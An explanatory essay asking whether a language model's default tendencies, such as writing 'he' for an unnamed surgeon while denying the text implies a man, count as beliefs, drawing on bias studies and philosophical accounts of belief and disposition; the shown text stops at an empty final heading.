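# Do a Language Model's Default Inference Dispositions Count as Beliefs?

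## The question, and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a model continues a text, it often adds details that the text did not contain, such as an unnamed character's sex, nationality or motive. When asked whether the text supports those details, the same model often answers no. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what it takes to believe something, and a tendency that is consistent in ordinary use but not under questioning is a hard case for them.

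Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that people commonly invoke beliefs to explain what models do and to define harmful behaviour that depends on intent, although the field has lacked a systematic test of whether the concept applies. They find that "belief" usefully describes highly capable models, and that the more capable a model is, the better an inferred belief generally predicts its outputs. If so, it matters which of a model's tendencies count as beliefs.

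In an example with made-up numbers, a model fills in the missing word in "The surgeon finished the operation, then ... phoned the family". In 100 samples, it writes "he" 80 times and "she" or "they" 20 times. In 100 fresh conversations, someone shows it the same sentence and asks whether it follows that the surgeon is a man. It answers no 99 times. Does the model believe that surgeons are men?

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes asserting something as vouching for one's own belief in it. The 99 denials could therefore be lies only if the model asserts things at all, which philosophers dispute, and believes otherwise. Likewise, the word "he" is a mistake on the model's part only if it ​comes from a false belief. Without such a belief, "bias" refers to a slant in the output rather than an opinion the model holds.

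Both halves of the case have real counterparts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that ten models assigned to "he", "she" and "they" for 60 occupations. For "surgeon", "he" came first in eight of the ten models. This is weaker evidence about surgeons than it looks, because the prompts were multiple-choice questions and "he" also came first for most other jobs. The smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, ranked "he" first for every occupation, including nurse and receptionist, so its result for "surgeon" seems to have little to do with surgeons. A larger model from the same family ranked "she" first for surgeon, firefighter and nearly every other occupation.

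*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models for stereotypes in two ways. An indirect test had the model match men's and women's names, or similar words, to attributes. A direct test asked how far it agreed with a sentence stating the stereotype. On gender and occupation, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the stereotyped match in 97% of trials and agreed with the stereotyped sentence in 26%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the direct test offered "neutral" as an answer and counted it as free of stereotype, while the indirect test required a choice. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already found stereotyped associations in models that showed no bias on existing benchmarks.

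### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next token in passage after passage of a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary conversations. The contents of the context window change as a conversation proceeds. This window holds the text that the model can take into account, including instructions, the user's questions and whatever the model has written so far.

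At each step the model computes a score z for every token it could write next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T), with the sum running over all tokens v.

T is the "temperature", which the developer or user sets. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and starts again. Suppose that at T = 1 the probabilities in the surgeon sentence are 0.80 for "he", 0.15 for "she" and 0.05 for "they". A hundred draws will give "he" about 80 times. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "he" to about 0.96. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which here is "he".

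So the figure of 80 in 100 reflects the sampling setting as well as the weights and the sentence. The same weights and probabilities produced all 100 samples, so the other 20 don't show the model changing its mind. A single sample reveals very little. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) describes a method that pools many continuations of one prompt, "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a", from Apertus-8B-Base. Women's names were followed mostly by caring, assisting and teaching jobs, with "nurse" and "teacher" prominent, while men's names were followed by professional, athletic and executive ones. Free writing can give quite different figures from a forced choice. In the tests behind the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which covered 22 models, GPT-4 produced "he" 48% of the time for stereotypically male occupations, and "she" or "they" only rarely.

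Each word the software draws becomes part of the input for later words. If "he" is in the context, "his wife" becomes more likely two sentences later and "her husband" less likely. A small early preference can therefore shape a whole story.

A model that has had only this first training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample dialogues and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This second stage need not affect all of a model's behaviour equally. Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on preferences for harmless answers and tested them every 100 steps. The models' agreement with stereotyped sentences fell, in one case to nearly zero, but their stereotyped matching in the indirect test stayed about the same. The evidence is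 limited to two small models and one dataset, but it makes it plausible that the surgeon model's "he" and its "no" come from different parts of its training.

Many current models also write reasoning text, which the user may or may not see, before they answer. As before, each sentence of reasoning joins the context and shifts the probabilities of what comes next. The effect varies a good deal between models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models attach words about careers and families, among others, to names such as "Ben" and "Julia", and scored the results from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score over fifteen stereotypes dropped from 0.589 to 0.181. Gemini 2.5 Flash's went from 0.519 to 0.491, a difference that could be due to chance,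 and Llama 3.3's did not change. A model that reasons may therefore revise its first tendency without being asked to, though some models evidently do not.

### Belief, and degrees of belief

Philosophers use "belief" in a more ordinary sense than people do in religion or politics. It covers whatever a person takes to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), including mundane facts such as having a head or there being a mug on the desk. Calling something a belief doesn't imply that the person doubts it or has thought about it carefully. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude someone takes toward a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A person can believe, doubt, hope or fear the same proposition.

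This complicates the surgeon case, because "surgeons are men" could mean that all surgeons are men, that most are, or that the surgeon in this sentence is. A person who believed only that most surgeons are men could write "he" and then consistently deny that anything follows about this surgeon.

A belief can be standing or occurrent. Someone who thinks plaid ties are hideous has that standing belief even while asleep or doing the accounts. It becomes occurrent when a plaid tie walks past and the thought comes to mind. If a language model has standing beliefs, the weights are the natural place to look for their basis, because they persist between conversations. An occurrent belief would have to happen while the model processes a particular text. The surgeon question mainly concerns a standing belief, since the 80 samples and the 99 denials come from separate conversations that share only the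 weights.

People also seem to believe things they have never thought about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Hardly anyone has considered this, but a person counts as tacitly believing it because they would have agreed at once if anyone had raised it. The surgeon model, however, does not give this kind of agreement when asked.

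Belief also seems to come in degrees. Philosophers and decision theorists measure a degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and often define it through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who would pay at most 75 cents for the ticket has a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open. Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to plain belief. For example, someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open.

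The model's 80 in 100 is the probability of a word at a place in a text, which depends on more than the surgeon's sex, so it can't simply be read as a credence of 0.8 that the surgeon is a man. Old-fashioned prose uses "he" for people of unknown sex, and a model that has learned from such prose may do the same. OLMo-2-1B writes receptionists as male, which shows how much a preference for a word can differ from any estimate about the people in a given job. Temperature, a setting in the sampling software, can also raise the word's probability from 0.80 to 0.96, and it would be odd if that made the model more confident about the surgeon.

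But if a credence of about 0.8 does lie behind the pronoun, the two results don't contradict each other. The question "Does it follow?" is about whether the sentence guarantees that the surgeon is a man, and someone who thought this 80% likely should still say no. The model is inconsistent only if its default treats the surgeon's sex as settled, or at least as better supported than its answer to the question implies.

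### What a disposition is

Philosophers have a more careful notion for what this report has so far called a "tendency". They call it a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions. To say that salt is soluble means roughly that it would dissolve if put in water, and to say that a wine glass is fragile means roughly that it would break if struck. Being struck is the stimulus condition of the glass's disposition, and breaking is its manifestation. The simplest general definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the Simple Conditional Analysis, is that a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

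An object can have a disposition that it never shows. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years and then melts in a fire was fragile all along. A glass wrapped in enough packing material will survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile, which is a problem for the simple definition. Philosophers call such a disposition masked, meaning that it is present but something stops it from showing.

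The surgeon model has a disposition in this sense. The stimulus is the sentence with the gap, and the manifestation is the word "he". Unlike the glass's disposition, this one is a matter of chance, since the same stimulus sometimes produces "he" and sometimes "she". It is also hard to decide how broadly to describe it. Solubility has one clear stimulus and one clear manifestation. Fragility is broader, because a fragile thing may shatter or crack when struck or twisted. "Writes 'he' in this sentence" is narrow, like solubility. "Takes surgeons to be men" is much broader still, since it should show up in stories, translations, guesses about names and advice on whom to address as "sir". The 80 samples establish the narrow disposition but are only weak evidence for the broad one, which looks far more like a belief.

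### Two simple answers

One simple answer is that the default is a belief because it steers what the model writes. Beliefs are supposed to guide action, as when a person walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in there. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses this account to argue that AI agents can have beliefs. A language model acts by writing, and if its aim is to continue the story well, "he" is the word to choose in a world where the surgeon is a man. On this account, we can attribute the belief to the model without finding an explicit thought about surgeons, just as we can attribute a belief to the woman without finding her thinking about her fridge. The weakness of this answer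 is that it takes little to steer an output. OLMo-2-1B's preference for "he" also steers what it writes, but it would be strange to conclude that the model believes every nurse is a man.

The opposite answer is that the default is not a belief, because the model rejects it on consideration. To believe something is to regard it as true, and the usual way to find out what someone regards as true is to ask. If a sincere person understands the question, has no reason to hide anything and still says no, then on the face of it they don't believe it. The model answers no 99 times in 100, which makes its answers more consistent than its choice of pronouns. But this reasoning assumes sincerity, and the training results of Zhao and colleagues are a reason for caution about that assumption. If training for harmless answers can change a model's answers about a stereotype and leave its matching of names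 to jobs almost unchanged, a "no" may show only which answers the training rewarded. A similar doubt arises about people, who may sincerely reject a stereotype but still be quicker to sort words in line with it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the quicker sorting reveals a belief or only an association picked up from the surrounding culture.

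## What a default inference disposition is

A person can quickly link "surgeon" with "man" in a sorting task without concluding anything about any surgeon. A model that writes "he" after "surgeon" might also be only linking words. Before asking whether the model's tendency is a belief, we need a way to describe it, measure it and distinguish it from a link between words.

A default inference disposition is a tendency to draw a certain conclusion from a certain input when nothing prompts reconsideration. Describing one means specifying the input, the conclusion and the conditions. In the surgeon case, the input is the sentence with the gap, and the conclusion is that the surgeon is a man. The model continues the text freely at temperature 1, without reasoning beforehand or being told to watch for assumptions.

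The conclusion is the proposition that the surgeon is a man, so the word "he" is only evidence that the model has drawn it. "His wife" two sentences later would be further evidence, as would a masculine noun in a French translation. The input also has to leave the conclusion open. If the sentence had called the surgeon a father of two, "he" would only repeat what the text already implied.

### Baselines and a simple measure

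Different conditions can produce different defaults. An instruction to use gender-neutral language might turn nearly every "he" into "they". Chat products often run under hidden instructions from the developer, so behaviour that looks unprompted may already be a response to a prompt. Claude Opus 4.1's stereotype score also fell sharply when Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on. Neither score is the model's default in an absolute sense. The lower one describes what users see if reasoning is normally on, although in some of that reasoning the model may be reconsidering its first inference. A claim about a default therefore has to state its baseline, which is the prompt, the sampling settings and the reasoning allowed.

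Even with the baseline fixed, a raw count can mislead, because a model may write "he" for almost anyone. A simple remedy is to subtract the rate for a neutral control:

D = (rate of the conclusion given the input) − (rate of the conclusion given the control)

Suppose the model writes "he" in 80 of 100 samples for "surgeon" and in 50 of 100 when "person" replaces it. Then D = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. With 100 samples of each sentence, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.17 to 0.43. A model like OLMo-2-1B, which ranked "he" first for every occupation, could write "he" in nearly all the "surgeon" samples and still score close to zero if it wrote "he" about as often for "person".

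D also depends on temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for "surgeon", and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for "person". The sampling formula then gives these results:

| Temperature | "he" for "surgeon" | "he" for "person" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

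At temperature zero the default seems to disappear, even though the weights are the same, because the model picks "he" as the most likely word in both sentences. Someone with access to the model's scores can still measure the default. The formula implies that ln(p(he)/p(she)) = (z(he) − z(she))/T, so multiplying by T gives the gap between the two scores, which doesn't depend on temperature. That gap is about 1.67 for "surgeon" and 0.51 for "person", so replacing "person" with "surgeon" increases the gap in favour of "he" by about 1.16.

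The control has to be chosen as carefully as the settings. "The person finished the operation" still describes surgery, which may itself make "he" more likely, so subtracting this control isolates the effect of the word "surgeon". Measuring the effect of the whole scene would require a control such as "The person finished the work".

### Inference or association

A large D shows that "surgeon" makes "he" more likely, but not why. In *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, Valaris (2020) gives the example of Jacinta, who hears the doorbell and comes to believe that Amit is home. Habit alone or some odd wiring in her brain could have produced this belief. But if she inferred it, she believes it on the grounds that the doorbell is ringing, and in some sense treats the ringing as support.

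New information can usually overturn inferences of this kind. We can reasonably infer that Tweety the bird can fly, until we learn that Tweety is an emu. Philosophers call the extra fact a defeater. In the surgeon case, a defeater might be that every surgeon at the hospital is a woman. If the prompt includes this fact and the model still writes "he" 80 times in 100, its tendency looks like a reflex.

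A drop in "he" would not show that a model had used the information about the surgeon, because the word "woman" could raise "she" by association alone. The test also needs a sentence with similar words but no bearing on the surgeon, such as "Every patient at the hospital is a woman." Suppose two models both start at 80 for "he". The first falls to 3 when told that the surgeons are women, but only to 78 when told that the patients are. The second falls to 30 in both cases. The first responds to what the information implies about the surgeon, while the second seems to respond to the word "woman".

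Another sign of inference is that the conclusion carries over into later text and other tasks. Later text is weaker evidence, because a "he" already in the context makes "his wife" more likely whatever produced the "he". A stronger test is to stop the model before it writes any pronoun and give it a task that depends on the surgeon's sex, such as choosing between "Mr" and "Ms" on an envelope. If the model has concluded that the surgeon is a man, it should tend to choose "Mr".

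Rewording helps show whether the tendency depends on a particular word. "The doctor who performed the operation" describes much the same person as "the surgeon". If "he" drops to the control rate under several such descriptions, the tendency depends more on the word "surgeon" than on any view about people who operate. No single result is decisive, since people's inferences can also depend on wording. But a tendency that passes all these tests is much harder to explain as a link between two words. The indirect test that Zhao and colleagues used, in which models matched names to attributes, can't show this by itself, because a model could match names to jobs in a stereotyped way without drawing any conclusion about a particular person.

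Valaris would require more than a good record on such tests. He defends the "Taking Condition", which says that someone reasons to a response only if they respond partly because they take their circumstances to support it. He considers this "taking" a belief-like state that can be correct or incorrect, rational or irrational. His opponents explain reasoning through dispositions alone, typically dispositions to follow rules. Valaris replies that everyday inferences have too many possible defeaters for any plausible set of rules to capture. If he is right, a model that infers, in his sense, that the surgeon is a man already has something like a belief that being a surgeon supports being a man. Calling the model's default an inference in that sense would therefore prejudge whether it counts as a belief, so the definition of a default inference disposition must use "inference" in the weaker,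 dispositional sense.

### Whether the conclusion is about surgeons at all

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise an objection that no result on these tests would answer. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither. These need not be explicit thoughts, since a speaker's behaviour can show implicit beliefs about what words mean even if she can't state them. But they hold that an implicit belief requires inner units that correspond to the things it is about, and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things.

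Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model lacks such beliefs about meaning. The software that splits text into tokens looks for frequent strings of characters, so tokens need not be units of meaning. Each token gets one number and one vector, or list of numbers, so "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can also process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as language. Finally, training rewards only predicting tokens. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. The surgeon model would believe at most that "he" often follows "surgeon", which may well be true and isn't about surgeons.

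They also point to sampling. When a woman they call Sita gives directions to New York University, she may choose among several wordings that all express the same proposition. A model samples from tokens that share no such proposition, and each choice constrains the next, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. The surgeon sentence fits this description, since a reader would ordinarily learn different things from "he" and "she".

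The best reply starts by pointing out that the claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then changes each token's vector layer by layer based on the tokens around it. By the later layers, "bat" can have quite different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The information needed to tell the two meanings apart is therefore available inside the model, even though the starting vector lacks it.

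The point about training is also weaker than it looks, because what training rewards doesn't determine what a system learns in order to get the reward. A pupil graded only on filling gaps in a history text may learn some history because it helps her fill the gaps. Likewise, a model might learn to represent facts about surgeons because they help it predict texts about surgeons. Whether a particular model does so is an empirical question about its internal states.

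This reply doesn't show that the vectors refer to anything outside the text. Some philosophers argue that they do by appealing to externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind fix what her words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version by Mandelkern and Linzen. In one example, Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, though she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models can refer in the same way, because they learn from words with a history of meaningful use.

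Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. They also imagine a community whose language has English syntax but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical proxies for meaning. An externalist can accept the example but reject the conclusion, because externalism allows two systems with the same internal states to refer to different things if their histories differ.

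The objection therefore doesn't rule out beliefs about surgeons, but anyone who attributes such a belief to the model needs evidence about what it represents as well as counts of pronouns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers supply the meaning of a model's output by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. On their view, the reader concludes that the surgeon is a man. Even if they are right, the default remains, though only as the model's stable tendency to produce text that leads readers to that conclusion.

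### Inferring and believing a conditional

Suppose the model infers that someone is a man from the information that they are a surgeon. It need not also believe "if someone is a surgeon, they are a man". Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why not every inference can require such a belief.

The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then has to add D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on. Months later, after more than a thousand steps, Achilles is still writing in his notebook.

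Each time, the Tortoise accepts another conditional but doesn't draw the conclusion. If every inference required believing a conditional that links its premises to its conclusion, and applying that belief were another inference, nobody could finish a single inference. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without another such belief. The philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*).

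A model can therefore have either the disposition or the belief without the other. It might write "he" for surgeons without storing the claim that surgeons are men. It might also affirm, when asked, that most surgeons are men, and still write "she" half the time. Carroll's regress doesn't show which of these describes a given model, because it proves only that some inferences must work without a further premise. The surgeon inference could still rely on a belief about surgeons.

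### General beliefs as habits of inference

Another tradition treats certain beliefs as nothing more than habits of inference. In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), Frank Ramsey held that our laws are rules for judging, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". He had earlier read "all Fs are Gs" as an endless conjunction (this F is a G, that F is a G, and so on). *Epilogue: Ramsey's Ubiquitous Pragmatism* quotes his conclusion after he gave up that reading, "if it isn't a conjunction, it isn't a proposition at all." *Ramsey, Frank Plumpton (1903–1930)*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a general claim of this kind is a rule for forming judgements and has no truth value of its own.

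On this view, a general belief about surgeons is a habit of inference, and a model that treats a surgeon in a text as a man has that sort of habit. It doesn't also need to store a sentence about surgeons in its weights. Carroll's regress no longer applies either, because the general belief is the inferential step itself, not another premise that requires a further step. A follower of Ramsey could add that if accepting the conditional means being ready to infer Z, the Tortoise only claims to accept it.

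Habits of inference can be right or wrong, as beliefs can, though one might object that they can't. Teichmann (2014), in *Ryle on hypotheticals*, notes that Ramsey's view leaves room for disagreement. If one person's rule is to regard any F as a G and another's is to regard it as a non-G, events can prove one of them right when they meet an F. The surgeon model's habit could likewise prove wrong whenever the surgeon turns out to be a woman.

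The word "regard" raises a harder problem. Writing "he" shows that the model regards the surgeon as a man only if the pronoun expresses a judgement about the surgeon, which is what the tests for inference were meant to establish. An 80 per cent tendency also looks more like a degree of confidence about each surgeon than a rule for all surgeons. *Ramsey test*, an article on a personal wiki, quotes a footnote in which Ramsey also accounts for such degrees. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both doubt p, they add p hypothetically to what they know and fix their degrees of belief in q on that basis. So for Ramsey, a conditional opinion can come in degrees and need not rest on a universal rule.

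In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle, who explained belief in general through dispositions, described law statements as inference tickets, which license whoever holds them to move from one factual statement to another. Having a licence to make an inference is different from having a habit of making it, and a person can have either without the other. The surgeon model has the habit of moving from "surgeon" to "he", but when someone asks whether the sentence supports that step, it answers no, in effect denying that the step is licensed.

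In the conclusion of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong described beliefs about particular facts as structures in the mind that represent reality, like parts of a map. He described general beliefs as dispositions to extend that map according to general rules, in the same sense that brittleness is a disposition. For example, a person who believes that all emus are flightless and learns that Tweety is an emu adds to her map that Tweety can't fly.

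On Armstrong's account, the general belief in the surgeon case depends on particular ones. The default could be a belief that surgeons are men only if it adds to a map the belief that this surgeon is a man. If a model is disposed to produce the word "he" but has no representation of the surgeon, it has no map to extend. Armstrong's account thus clearly explains how a default could be a belief, but it again raises the question Hattiangadi and Schoubye asked about what a model represents.

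### Belief as a disposition to reason

Ramsey and Armstrong tie habits of inference to general beliefs. A more recent account extends the idea to beliefs of every kind, including the belief that this surgeon is a man. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one typical mark of belief is a disposition to treat its content as true in inference. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) make the stronger claim that believing p at least partly consists in an automatic, "defeasible or default" disposition to treat p as true in reasoning.

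They say that a person treats p as true in practical reasoning if she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use on the condition that p. For example, Renzo has to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. He compares a certain $3 with an average of $4.50 and takes the express. He ignores the chance that the scanner will reject his ticket, so he treats it as true that the scanner will accept it.

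Suppose instead that Renzo includes a 0.0001 chance of rejection, which would force him to buy a second ticket. The averages become $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he still takes the express. He acts just as he would if he took the scanner for granted, but he hasn't treated it as true that his ticket will work. A model that writes "he" could be in the same position. It might assign a probability of 0.8 to the surgeon being a man and produce the pronoun that fits best, without treating the matter as settled. We can't tell from one pronoun whether the model treats it as settled, but we might be able to tell from its later reasoning, for instance if it rules out a suspect in a detective story because the surgeon was a man and the suspect is a woman.

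Ross and Schroeder argue that people need default dispositions because their resources for reasoning are limited. Nobody can consider every remote possibility before acting, and reasoning first about which ones to ignore would start a regress. So people must automatically treat some uncertain propositions as true, though this would be dangerous if nothing could override it. For example, Sarah's friend wants an almond butter sandwich, and Sarah hands her the one on the right because the person who made the sandwiches said it was almond butter. When Sarah's nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him tuna. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right hasn't changed, but if it is actually peanut butter, it could kill him. On Ross and Schroeder's account, her disposition to rely on what she was told can persist even though the danger overrides it.

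An overridden default can therefore still be a belief, but the surgeon case differs from that example, where the disposition is overridden because the consequences of a mistake are salient. In the surgeon case nothing is at stake, and the model withdraws the conclusion as soon as someone asks whether it follows. A closer parallel would be a model that writes "he" in a story but checks the surgeon's sex before addressing a formal letter.

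In *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, Wimmer (2021) argues that someone can believe p without being disposed to treat p as true in reasoning. He imagines Numan, a creature much like a human except that separate parts of her brain handle memory, perception, speech and reasoning. Surgeons remove the part that handles reasoning. Numan can still remember p, consciously judge that p is true and assert it when asked. She acts on p when no reasoning is needed, and is surprised if p appears to be false. Wimmer concludes that she still believes p, although she has lost the reasoning disposition. The surgery removes the disposition rather than just masking it, the way packing masks a glass's fragility, because the part of her brain that made reasoning possible is gone.

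A defender might reply that Numan does have the disposition, since she would treat p as true if she reasoned. Wimmer considers several versions of this reply. If the conditional is true merely because its "if" part is false, then a stone has the disposition too, for every proposition, since stones never reason. If the conditional must hold in every possible case, ordinary believers fail the test, because a sleepy or stressed person may reason without a belief coming to mind. If it must hold only in the closest possible cases, a believer can still fail. Wimmer imagines someone who falsely believes that Liège is in France and has a tiny wizard living inside them, who corrects their false beliefs whenever they are about to reason. While asleep, this person has the belief, but would not rely on it if they started to reason.

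In Wimmer's view, dropping the words "in reasoning" doesn't fix the claim either. If merely judging that p counts as treating p as true, the claim no longer links belief to reasoning. If treating p as true means setting it up as a premise, Numan may well have lost that ability too.

These cases count against a claim about every possible believer, and Wimmer accepts that a weaker claim about normal believers may still be true. The Numan case can also be challenged, because acting on p to get what one wants already looks like a simple kind of reasoning. But even if Wimmer is right, his argument gives little support for attributing a belief to the surgeon model, because it shows that a believer can lack the reasoning disposition, not that having the disposition is enough for belief. Numan still counts as a believer largely because she judges that p and says so when asked. The surgeon model is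 nearly the opposite case, since it has a tendency that looks like inference but answers no when asked about the conclusion.

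## Belief as a pattern of dispositions or a functional role

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions, so a default inference disposition could be part of a belief. But the surgeon model's disposition to write "he" is only one disposition, and the model is also disposed to answer no when asked whether it follows that the surgeon is a man. A dispositionalist therefore has to say how much of the pattern a believer needs and whether a denial rules out the belief.

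### Acting as if something were true

In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. They also skate warily, shudder and picture accidents. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, points out that this list includes feelings and acts of imagination as well as outward behaviour. Philosophers nevertheless usually class Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who explains the mind through outward behaviour alone.

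Other dispositionalists focused on action. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Stalnaker paired his account of belief with an account of desire, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* calls accounts like these "narrow" dispositionalism because they leave out conscious experience, and calls accounts that include it "wide".

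Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so we cannot infer a belief from behaviour without assuming a desire. Roderick Chisholm made a similar point with the example of a man named Geronimo, who believes that his aunt's train arrives in 25 minutes. Geronimo is disposed to go to the station only if he wants to pick her up and has some idea of how to get there.

The surgeon model's 80 pronouns fit three different aims, and which belief they reflect, if any, depends on the aim. If the model aims to predict the next word, "he" is a good choice wherever writers usually put "he" after "surgeon", and the belief behind it is about texts. If it aims to describe a real person correctly, "he" is a good choice only if the surgeon is a man. If it aims to write a story, the surgeon has no sex until the author decides on one, and the author can't be mistaken about that decision, just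 as a novelist can't be mistaken about giving her detective red hair.

*AI Wellbeing* concludes that on narrow dispositionalist theories such as Stalnaker's or Marcus's, even a simple system trained by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. If the surgeon model does have beliefs, we still have to find out which ones. It could help to change the task so that the possible aims lead to different outputs. For instance, a user might explain that the sentence is about her own surgeon and that she will send the surgeon the finished text. A model that had only been inventing a character would then have a reason to ask about the surgeon's gender or write "they", but a model that took the surgeon to be a man would not.

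### Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism

Schwitzgebel's own account requires a much richer pattern. He begins with stereotypes, which are clusters of properties we tend to associate with a thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of a belief is made up of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge is disposed to say so, to look there if she wants one, to feel surprised if she finds the fridge empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house.

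These dispositions are of three kinds. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to speak and act, and phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion or forming a new desire. To believe something is to have dispositions that match the stereotype well enough in the respects that matter in the context. Schwitzgebel compares believing to being hot-tempered, which consists only in tendencies such as flaring up at small provocations and cooling off slowly.

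On this view no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even a feeling of inward assent isn't enough, because people can feel it toward a sentence they don't understand, or while deceiving themselves. This counts against both of the simple answers to the surgeon case, that writing "he" establishes the belief and that saying no rules it out. The answer depends on how many of the other dispositions are present and how central they are to the stereotype. Schwitzgebel thinks people with a real mixture of dispositions are often best described as somewhere between believing and not believing.

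The dispositions in a stereotype also hold only "all else being equal". Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy, so he offers his guest none and may even deny having any. Schwitzgebel excuses this deviation, so it doesn't count against the belief. He would also excuse Joe for keeping quiet if speaking would set off a bomb. But if Joe denies having beer and no outside cause, intention to lie or misunderstanding explains his denial, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

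Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule can separate excused deviations from unexcused ones, but he identifies two things that people weigh. One is how much of the rest of the pattern also fails. Joe's lie leaves most of the pattern intact, because he still thinks about his beer and would be surprised to find it gone. The other is how much the failure matters to whoever is describing the person. A child might have memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 without being sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone predicting her score on a quiz about dates might say that she believes they landed there in 1620, but in other contexts that description would be misleading.

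The surgeon model's denials could be excused if training for harmless answers taught it to answer no whenever a question mentions sex and jobs together. Its position would then be a little like Joe's with the bomb. We would expect it to answer no to questions that look like tests for gender bias, but otherwise treat the surgeon as a man. It would address the envelope to "Mr" and, two sentences later, give "her husband" a very low probability, which is the nearest measurable counterpart to surprise. If those other outputs agree with the denial instead, the pronoun is the exception, and the model doesn't match the dispositional stereotype for believing that the surgeon is a man.

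This excuse is weaker than Joe's, because the bomb is outside Joe and has nothing to do with how he learned about the beer. The model's "he" and its "no" both come from training, so we can't treat one as the model's own opinion and the other as interference just because they came from different stages of training. We need to know which one the model's other dispositions support.

### Belief without consciousness

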